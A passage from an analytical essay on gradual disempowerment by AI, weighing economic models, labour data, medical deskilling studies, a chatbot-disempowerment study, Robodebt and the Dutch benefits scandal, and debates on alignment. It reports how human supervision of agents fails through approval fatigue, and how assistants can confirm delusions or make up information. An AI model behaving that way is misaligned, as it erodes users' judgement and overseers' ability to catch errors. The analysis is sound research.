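| 10 that always fail | 2, then done by hand | 10 + 40 hours |

The project now takes 65 hours of human work, so delegation saves time even though the agent plans very badly, but people still do more than half of the work. If the agent succeeded at every piece and each check took ten minutes, human work would fall to five hours. How much human work remains therefore depends on how reliable the agent is and how long its results take to check, as well as on who makes the plan.

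Conventional software could also take over some of the planning. It already solves many of the problems in Corrêa and colleagues' test within seconds. Its main weakness is that someone has to write a precise description of the problem first. A language model could write that description for the software to work from, and *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) is part of a line of research on this approach.

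A reliable checker can also make up for a bad planner. If a model produces a valid plan only 5% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 attempts is valid is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This works for delivery routes because a program can test whether the package would arrive, but nobody has a program that can test whether a plan for reforming a hospital would work. Planning software therefore helps most in areas where language models already do well, and people would still have to do much of the planning in other areas.

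### If planning stays a human skill

That is a serious problem for the fourth step. If people still have to do the planning, employers still need them, and they can ask for wages and refuse to work. Governments still need officials who can organise a vaccination campaign or a war. Implicit alignment would therefore survive at least in part.

Current practice partly supports this objection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems. OpenAI hopes to have a more independent automated researcher by March 2028, so it clearly expects AI to take over some of this work.

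Korinek and Suh's wage model shows how much protection a lasting human skill could give. Suppose machines learn 90% of tasks and never learn the other 10%, which are planning. Let P be the fraction of people who can plan and K the amount of capital. With the same assumptions as in the earlier wage table, output is

Y = 1 / (0.9²/K + 0.1²/P)

and each planner earns Y² × 0.1²/P². Someone who can't plan has to compete with machines on the other tasks, and earns Y² × 0.9²/K². Before automation, everyone earned 1.

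| Capital | People who can plan | Output | Planner's wage | Wage of others | Planners' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Everyone | 11 | 1.2 | – | 11% |
| 100 | Everyone | 55 | 31 | – | 55% |
| 1,000 | Everyone | 93 | 86 | – | 93% |
| 100 | One in ten | 9 | 86 | 0.007 | 93% |

If everyone can plan, building more machines eventually helps workers, because planning becomes the bottleneck. With enough capital, nearly all income goes to wages even though machines do 90% of the tasks, which is the opposite of what the case for gradual disempowerment predicts.

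In the last row, planners still receive 93% of output, so labour as a whole looks powerful, but nine people in ten earn less than 1% of what they earned before. In reality, such a gap would give people a very strong reason to learn to plan, and employers a reason to teach them. The objection is therefore strong if most people can learn to plan well enough, but weak if planning is a rare talent or a few people control access to the work.

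### Would only a few planners be enough?

Defenders of the four-step argument can reply that an automated economy might need very few planners. One senior researcher can already direct a lot of machine work. Udinmwen reports that some spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, about the cost of 40 employees on $150,000 a year. If a thousand such people could plan the work of a whole industry, everyone else in it would lose the power to strike.

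But unreliable agents need many supervisors. The 120-hour project still took 65 hours of a person's time, so an industry with 100,000 workers would need about 54,000 to produce the same amount. Even if a person spent only five hours checking each such project, the industry would need more than 4,000. These people would have different employers, families and political opinions. The reply holds only if agents are very good at everything except planning, and one person can plan for a huge number of them.

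Even if that happened, the result would be concentrated power, not the disempowerment of everyone. Someone would still decide what to build and whom it was for. Kulveit and colleagues draw this distinction, noting that the existing debate often focuses on a small group of people gaining power, while they also worry about AI systems gaining power at people's expense. If machines couldn't plan, a small group could still take power, but AI systems would be much less likely to.

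A defender might say that competition would leave planners with little real choice, because a manager who planned for the public good and lost money would soon be replaced by one who didn't. This is a fair description of many managers today. But planners whom no machine could replace would have more bargaining power than they do, and could use it to demand changes in the rules. They might not use it to help anyone else, and most people could still end up depending on the goodwill of a small class. That would be a serious loss of influence, and perhaps a permanent one if the class could pass its position on.

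The four-step argument therefore establishes less than it seems to. Its first three steps require only capable systems and self-interested people, but the fourth also requires that little human work remains or that few people can do it.

### Where the main accounts assume planning

Critch's Production Web story can't show whether the risk remains if language models never plan well. Each of its slow versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with the invention of an algorithm that combines language processing with "planning capabilities". The software uses these capabilities throughout, and in the version where engineering comes first, a later program decides what the companies should build next. The story requires good task planning over long periods, though not a plan against people.

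If language models never plan well, software tools would still spread through companies, and companies that refused them might still fall behind. But companies would need people to organise new factories and respond to unexpected shortages, so they couldn't form a self-sufficient economy in which it makes no commercial difference whether people have food or oxygen.

Critch's idea of agent-agnostic processes doesn't solve this. People could carry out the planning steps, but the outcome depends on who carries them out. If people remained the best planners, competitive pressure would remove them from the work they did slowly but keep them in planning, because a company that dismissed its planners would lose to one that kept them.

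Kulveit and colleagues assume even more capable AI, which outcompetes people in almost every role. They expect it to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. The word "incremental" in their title describes how AI improves and doesn't imply a limit on how capable it becomes.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why earlier machines didn't have this effect. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still had to work out when arithmetic was useful, so they moved into more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it increasingly does that higher-level reasoning too. This comes close to conceding the objection, because if AI remained poor at deciding which problem to solve and in what order, it would be more like a calculator than they expect, and history would give more reason to think that people would find other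 work.

Some of what Kulveit and colleagues describe would still happen with weaker systems. Even a model that plans poorly can be cheap to copy and can work all night, and employers don't pay payroll tax on it. Expecting automation could also discourage people from training for jobs that are never fully automated. These effects could reduce many people's bargaining power, but they wouldn't by themselves produce a society that can function without people, which the paper's worst outcomes require.

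### Small disruptions that add up to a collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route to catastrophe that requires less capable AI. Under her "accumulative hypothesis", many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a large total. She calls the usual accounts of AI catastrophe "decisive", because in them an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the standard example, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips gets rid of people because they might switch it off, or because their bodies contain useful atoms.

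The process begins with a disturbance such as a software bug or a corrupted dataset. It spreads because other systems rely on the one that failed. It can then grow, either because each system builds on the last one's errors or because the effects feed back to where they began. Finally, the whole network may pass a threshold and change abruptly. Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the military, where trouble in one can spread to the others.

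Her main illustration is a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, which she calls MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. People use AI to make deepfakes and personalised propaganda, until rational public debate is nearly impossible and even a message from a friend may be a convincing fake. Criminals break into smart mirrors and refrigerators to steal identities, and link hijacked devices into networks that attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

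Meanwhile, democracies have adopted the kind of mass surveillance once associated with authoritarian states. People censor themselves because someone might be watching, and AI systems unfairly single some of them out. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, each with its own technology and financial system.

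In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and people riot as services fail. Years of propaganda have left them too divided to restore order easily. AI faults that were once minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Any one of these problems might have been manageable, but together they may do irreversible damage.

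People can do the planning this scenario requires, such as choosing the cyberattack's targets or deciding that a government should watch its citizens. AI makes their work cheaper and more effective, and it doesn't need a long-term aim to do so. Some systems in the scenario are very capable, handling their own maintenance and even creative development, which helps explain the job losses. But the accumulative hypothesis doesn't depend on that detail, because forged videos, insecure devices and unstable trading programs could weaken a society even if most people still had jobs.

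The hypothesis does depend on whether damage keeps outpacing repair, and on whether society can rebuild after a collapse. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10, and each year new disruptions reduce this capacity by 1 while repairs restore 0.4. Its capacity then falls by 0.6 a year. It could survive a shock of size 5 during the first eight years, but after the ninth its capacity would be 4.6 and the same shock would cause a collapse. If repairs restored 1 each year, capacity would stay at 10 and that shock would never cause a collapse.

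Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues on the first point, arguing that they include only feedback that makes the risks worse and leave out how people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries and who says that a society's ability to correct itself declines as damage builds up. But she doesn't show that this ability would decline faster than people could respond, and her scenario contains little successful resistance.

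Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent loss. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread worldwide, but much weaker evidence that the world couldn't recover, since most of the disrupted economies did. She also considers the objection that so many interacting effects are impossible to predict, and replies that recognising them would at least help people look for warning signs. This is a reason to study the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that a collapse is likely.

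The accumulative hypothesis also ends differently from *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kasirzadeh fears that institutions will stop working, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that they will work smoothly without people. After a collapse, people might be unable to secure food or safety, which would be absolute disempowerment. But the survivors would need one another's labour more than before, because machines would lack reliable electricity. Weak AI could therefore contribute to an existential catastrophe without making people unnecessary, but only if the damage were irreparable.

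### How the risk changes with what AI can do

AI that plans tasks well but has no plan against people could still produce nearly everything Kulveit and colleagues describe. Such systems could manage companies as well as work in them, so no large group of human planners would be left to bargain on everyone's behalf. People might stay comfortable for a long time through investments or benefits. If they lost that income, or if machines bid up the price of land and energy faster than incomes grew, their relative disempowerment could become absolute.

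If language models never plan well over long horizons, the outcome depends mostly on how many people are still employed to plan. Machines would take over short tasks, and people who couldn't move into planning would lose their wages and the power to strike. Some of them might lose even basic necessities if nobody supported them. But humanity as a whole would keep some influence through the people who still planned, so lasting absolute disempowerment of everyone is unlikely by this route.

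Narrow predictors are systems that only score, forecast or recommend, such as programs that estimate a borrower's risk or choose which video to show next. They can pursue bad proxies, and even pricing programs built on a table of numbers have learned to keep prices high at customers' expense. They can also help a government find its critics, but the government still needs people to arrest those critics, just as it needs people to build roads. This need for people would change if developers built a separate narrow system for almost every job, because employers care whether machines can cover the work, even if it takes many different machines.

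The table assumes no strategic planner in any of the three cases.

| Mechanism | Good task planners with no plan against people | Poor long-horizon planners | Narrow predictors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive delegation | Survives for most work, including management | Survives for short jobs and jobs that people can check cheaply | Survives for scoring, forecasting and recommending |
| Institutions needing people less | Survives, and could affect almost everyone | Survives in part, since institutions still need planners | Mostly fails, since people still do most of the work |
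| Loss of explicit control | Survives | Survives mainly for people who don't plan | Survives in part, through surveillance and manipulation |
| Harm from proxies and selection | Survives | Survives | Survives, but over a smaller range of decisions |
| Accumulated disruption | Survives | Survives | Survives in part, with people doing most of the planning |
| Likely result | Relative disempowerment, which could become absolute | Relative disempowerment of most people, with power concentrated among planners and owners | Limited relative disempowerment, and absolute disempowerment only after an unrecoverable collapse |

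## Evidence on whether people are losing influence

People lose influence when they become less able to change outcomes they object to. Automating a task doesn't by itself cause this. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 claims a year, and 60 of those claimants win on appeal. The office then lets software make the decisions. If 60 in every 100 wrongly refused claimants still win, they have as much influence as before, although no official reads their forms. If only ten in every 100 win, because nobody in the office can explain or change a decision, they have lost influence, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the officials did.

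Most of the available data show how much people use AI, not what they could still do without it. A driver who follows a navigation app every day can still choose to ignore it, but a bus company can't ignore its planning software if it has dismissed everyone who could plan a route.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page measured influence more directly, using 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy to check whose wishes predicted what the government did. They found that average citizens' wishes had little effect after controlling for those of rich citizens and interest groups. Others have disputed this, partly because rich and average citizens usually want the same things. Repeating such a study as governments adopt AI could show whether the link between opinion and policy is weakening. But the original data end in 2002, before modern AI, so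 weak public influence at any one time isn't evidence that AI caused it.

### Which indicators exist

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. Only some of their indicators exist as regular statistics.

| Proposed indicator | What anyone collects now |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | Statistical agencies publish it regularly |
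| AI's share of output, apart from labour and capital | National accounts don't separate it, and most income from AI appears as company profits |
| Major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and spending by unsupervised AI | No regular public count; business surveys mostly ask whether firms use AI |
| Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Company accounts and share prices give a partial picture |
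| Share of widely consumed content that AI creates | Scattered estimates, such as the music service Deezer's figures for new uploads |
| How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Occasional surveys and studies of chat records |
| Complexity of legislation | Researchers can calculate length and readability from published laws |
| Role of AI in courts, policymaking and security | Some governments publish registers of their algorithms, which leave out many security uses |
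| Whether democratic mechanisms still change outcomes | Indices such as V-Dem rate elections and courts, but don't test whether votes change policy |

The best data track trends that many things besides AI can cause. Labour's share of output can fall because of trade, for example, and laws can grow longer because legislators are closing loopholes. More informative figures, such as how much AI systems spend without supervision, are missing. Companies hold much of this information and have little reason to publish it.

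Even complete figures would need interpretation. If AI wrote half of all popular songs, listeners might have less influence over music, or they might have more because they could order exactly the songs they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an open research question how to tell helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence. They also don't know what level of any of these indicators should cause alarm.

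### Jobs and pay

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues use a higher figure, about 60%, because the two series cover different parts of the economy and are calculated differently. The Bureau's figure averaged about 64% between 1947 and 2000. Most of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI can't have caused most of it. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, foreign competition and the growth of a few dominant firms. The decline still fits the theory that economies are coming to need people less.

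In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

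The 19% is a gap between two groups, not a 19% fall in employment. If employment of young people in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would mean that their employment in exposed jobs had gone from 100 to about 89. The gap has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and Britain.

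Results from other countries are less clear. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that, since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed. A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the decline.

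Employers as a whole therefore still need about as many people as before, and this dependence is supposed to make institutions serve people. Young workers in exposed occupations have probably lost some bargaining power, since someone with fewer job offers is less able to refuse bad terms. Whether this loss spreads to other workers depends partly on whether employers stop training beginners or only train fewer of them during a slow period.

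People can also lose control of their work while keeping their jobs. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) examines how more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing experimented with generative AI. The team, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers. Where companies deployed the tools, people increasingly supervised tasks they had once done themselves. For instance, some customer service staff stopped talking to customers and began overseeing customers' conversations with a chatbot.

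Armstrong and Shah found that AI had no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some companies used it to let novices do work that once required experience, while other uses needed as much expertise as before, or more. Companies deployed AI in very different ways, and workers often decided for themselves when to use it. This is evidence against the idea that competition already leaves firms no choice. But these were large companies at an early stage of using AI, and a Google grant paid for part of the research. Employers' freedom to choose also isn't the same as workers' influence, because employers can use that freedom to create tedious supervisory jobs as well as interesting ones.

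The gap for young workers could also matter later. In *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*, Murray reports the MIT team's warning that fields such as medicine and computer science may need fewer beginners in the short term but will still need experienced people to interpret and test what AI produces. If a hospital or software company stops hiring beginners for ten years, it will have few people with ten years' experience to check its AI's output.

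### Can people still supervise the machines?

Supervision gives people influence only if they notice mistakes and can act on them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less its operator practises the work, and the less they know about the situation when something goes wrong. For example, a pilot who rarely flies by hand may have to take over in conditions that the autopilot can't handle.

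AI agents add to this problem by often asking for permission. Suppose an agent asks a programmer to approve 200 actions a day, and 199 of them are harmless. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take six hours and 40 minutes, so the programmer begins to approve them without reading. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. The programmer still has the formal power to stop the harmful action, but is unlikely to use it.

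The studies they draw on cover several ways in which supervision fails:

- People accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong, which researchers call automation bias.
- People agree with a system more often if they see its answer before forming their own.
- Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.
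- People writing essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions in one early experiment.

The evidence that people miss errors is stronger than the evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of ability. The essay experiment measured brain activity during writing, not skill at catching an agent's mistakes months later. Several of the reports about programmers are the programmers' own accounts of boredom. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to judge, whereas an agent acts and people have to keep track of a long series of steps. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

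Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak supervision could reinforce itself. Developers often train models on what users approve. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training favours models that produce more of them, which makes careful checking even less likely. This can happen without any model intending it, because approval is another proxy.

An organisation could measure its supervisors' influence by planting errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 decisions made by software and overrules ten. The software may rarely make mistakes, or the reviewer may rarely look closely. The organisation then secretly adds 20 decisions it knows are wrong, and the reviewer catches four. If real errors are about as hard to spot, the reviewer is missing four out of five, so the ten corrections imply that about 40 more errors got through. Repeating the test every few months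 would show whether the reviewer was getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors but warn that this is also workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

Medicine has some of the few direct tests of whether people lose skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still performed some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from before and after the AI was introduced, 1,443 in total. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

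The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez's review of research on AI and diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), classes this result as a signal, meaning that it suggests a hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study, but this trial instead measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

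| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. After the AI was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 27%. In Norway, the odds of finding a larger polyp were 5% lower after AI than before it, with a 95% interval from 18% lower to 11% higher. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in the Norwegian setting, but a smaller one is possible.

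Both results can be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so it is hard to conclude much about beginners. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal. Doctors may lose skill when they use AI, but the evidence doesn't show that they usually do.

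Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently kept to their own judgement, which made their answers on these written cases worse than the model's. If current models did as well with real patients, a hospital would have a reason to stop letting doctors overrule them. Supervisors can therefore lose influence by wrongly overruling a machine as well as by deferring to one.

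### What people hand over to a chatbot

Chat records can show how individuals delegate personal decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their two co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The paper defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or lead her to put economic needs above wildlife when that isn't what she really believes. Or she might be short of time and let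 it write a public comment that doesn't express her view.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three kinds of disempowerment.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant supports questionable beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information |
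| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks it to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, rated the rest for their potential for disempowerment. When it rated that potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who expressed regret or acted on a false belief. The researchers then used software to group similar conversations and summarise them without quoting anyone.

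More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, since two people choosing levels at random would pass it 62.5% of the time. It also counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, although the most striking figures depend on the difference between them.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. At rates this low, small rating errors matter a lot. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted beliefs would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues point out that low rates can still affect many people. At the measured rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000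 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those on health and wellness and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's words unchanged.

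Signs of actual harm were rarer still. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted and acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user regretted an action in 0.018%. Some users wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me". Both rates are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, which are especially hard to detect in a single conversation.

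Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models improve, fewer users complain about simple failures, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of those rated. The researchers couldn't determine the cause.

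Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often included regret. A company that trained its models only to please users might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic-style training uses to predict which answers are best, on 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering.

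The link to gradual disempowerment is indirect. Sharma and colleagues expect people working without AI to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If the assistants distort what their users believe or choose, and the teams still win because they are faster, an increasing amount of important work could stop reflecting anyone's values, even though people would still hold the jobs and sign the documents.

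The study didn't cover such teams or any competition between them. Its measure, situational disempowerment, can also change without a change in influence over society, and the reverse. A worker who understands why a machine has replaced her, and acts on her values in response, isn't situationally disempowered, though she has lost her income and her power to strike. A wealthy investor who lets a chatbot confirm that he is a prophet is situationally disempowered but may have as much power as before. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. The low rates they found are therefore reassuring about most conversations with one assistant, but they are weak evidence about whether institutions still respond to people.

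### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Very simple software has already helped governments take away people's ability to challenge decisions. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other half. The yearly income was A$26,000, so the software assumed A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which the person had truthfully reported earning nothing, and calculated a debt for benefits that the person had been entitled to.

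Officials had averaged incomes before, but the new scheme removed most of their checking and left recipients to disprove debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The agency could take the money from tax refunds or send debt collectors. From 2017, some members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal these rulings, but it continued the scheme. The rulings didn't bind later cases, and most recipients never learned of them because the tribunal didn't publish them.

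The government admitted in a November 2019 court case that a debt of this kind was unlawful, and it later agreed to refund the money. A federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for risk. The model took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, according to *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021). Officials reviewed high-scoring applications but weren't told why the scores were high. If they found a small mistake, such as a missing signature, the authority could demand the whole benefit back, often tens of thousands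 of euros. Many parents couldn't find out what they had done wrong.

Human decisions did more than software to ruin the Dutch families. People wrote the all-or-nothing rule on repayments, officials enforced it, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges. The government resigned the following month, and the state began paying victims at least €30,000 each.

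Neither system could plan, and both governments still needed their citizens. The cases show that people can lose recourse under much weaker conditions than the theory of gradual disempowerment requires. Each agency saved effort by shifting the burden of proof onto people who had little money or legal help, and the rest of the country barely noticed.

They also show that such a loss needn't be permanent. Lawyers brought cases, journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions, and judges could understand errors such as dividing a year's income by 26. Both governments could also stop the disputed practice and still pay benefits. Anyone who claims that handing decisions to machines is irreversible has to explain why these remedies would fail in future cases.

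Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that AI would weaken the courts, newspapers and elections as well as the benefits office. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal can't test this, because people still ran all the institutions that put things right. Those institutions also didn't undo all the harm. Some Dutch families had lost their homes or their children by the time the state apologised, and the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt demands.

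Researchers could get better evidence by tracking how such mistakes are corrected as governments automate more. They could record how long it takes to get from the first complaint to a remedy, what proportion of victims get their money back, and whether an agency can still do the work by hand when a court orders it to stop using its software. An agency that lost in court but no longer had staff who knew how to assess a claim would fit the theory much better than either of these two cases.

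## Whether aligned assistants and public resistance would stop it

Lawyers, journalists and judges ended Robodebt without help from AI. People facing a larger loss of influence could also ask AI assistants what was happening and what to do about it. Those who run companies and governments would probably have the best assistants. If the assistants were honest and did what their users wanted, it is hard to see how everyone could lose power.

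In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of the risk either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among some people. Davidson knows of no version that avoids both and is about as plausible as an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup. Everyone could conceivably lose power to well-aligned AI, but Davidson guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

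The argument relies on only a few people needing to keep control. Davidson expects a handful of countries and AI companies to dominate, with dozens of people running them. These people would have wealth, formal authority and truthful AI to tell them where their choices were leading. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable, as in the monthly version of the ten-firm example. At worst, a leader could stay in a bunker while AI systems competed for the economy, then come out and take charge of whatever their own systems had won.

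People outside the bunker might find this less reassuring. Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence, but mainly argues that researchers should treat that loss as a problem of misalignment or concentrated power, not as a separate risk. Krueger objected that a danger can deserve attention even if an AI takeover is more likely, and Davidson revised the post to allow for this.

### Whom an aligned system serves

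Much of the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. Suppose a pension fund manager is deciding whether to let an AI system vote the fund's shares in thousands of companies without human approval. Even a system that works perfectly could give the manager different advice depending on whom it serves.

| The system serves | Likely advice | Who could still lose influence |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer | Whatever the developer's rules allow | Anyone the rules don't mention |
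| The fund as an institution | Agree, if faster voting raises returns | The manager and the pensioners |
| The manager | Agree, if the manager can take the votes back | The pensioners |
| Humanity | Consider what would happen if every fund did this | Nobody, if the system understands what people want and other funds use similar ones |

Kulveit used roughly the first meaning of "aligned" in replying to Davidson, adding that the system should handle conflicts among the developer's wants tolerably well. But if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection, Kulveit agrees that the risk depends on misalignment. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also predicts that people will voluntarily hand over power to systems aligned with their users and developers, and says humanity would be unlikely to survive this for long.

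Davidson thinks AI that satisfied Kulveit's definition of alignment would leave much less to worry about, provided that it resolved conflicts as well as a fairly competent person. Krueger replied that misalignment is a very weak assumption for the argument to rely on, since current systems aren't aligned. Krueger also expects safe systems to perform noticeably worse than unsafe ones, so companies might know how to build aligned AI and still not use it.

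Kulveit's main reply concerns the second row of the table. Kulveit expects the AI systems inside institutions to serve the institutions, not the people nominally in charge of them. Those people often act more like servants of a company or state than its owners. For example, a chief executive who wants to stop an expansion has to persuade a board, lenders and several departments whose budgets depend on it. The executive might also have to persuade an AI system trained on the company's targets.

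Davidson asked why a system aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. The question matters because a system that did would be much less dangerous. Kulveit's argument requires that systems serve what institutions reward in practice, such as growth and revenue. That is plausible, since developers can measure these more easily than the public good. But a ministry's system that raised revenue and neglected the public would fail at the ministry's stated purpose, so Davidson could fairly call it misaligned.

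### Would honest advisers be enough?

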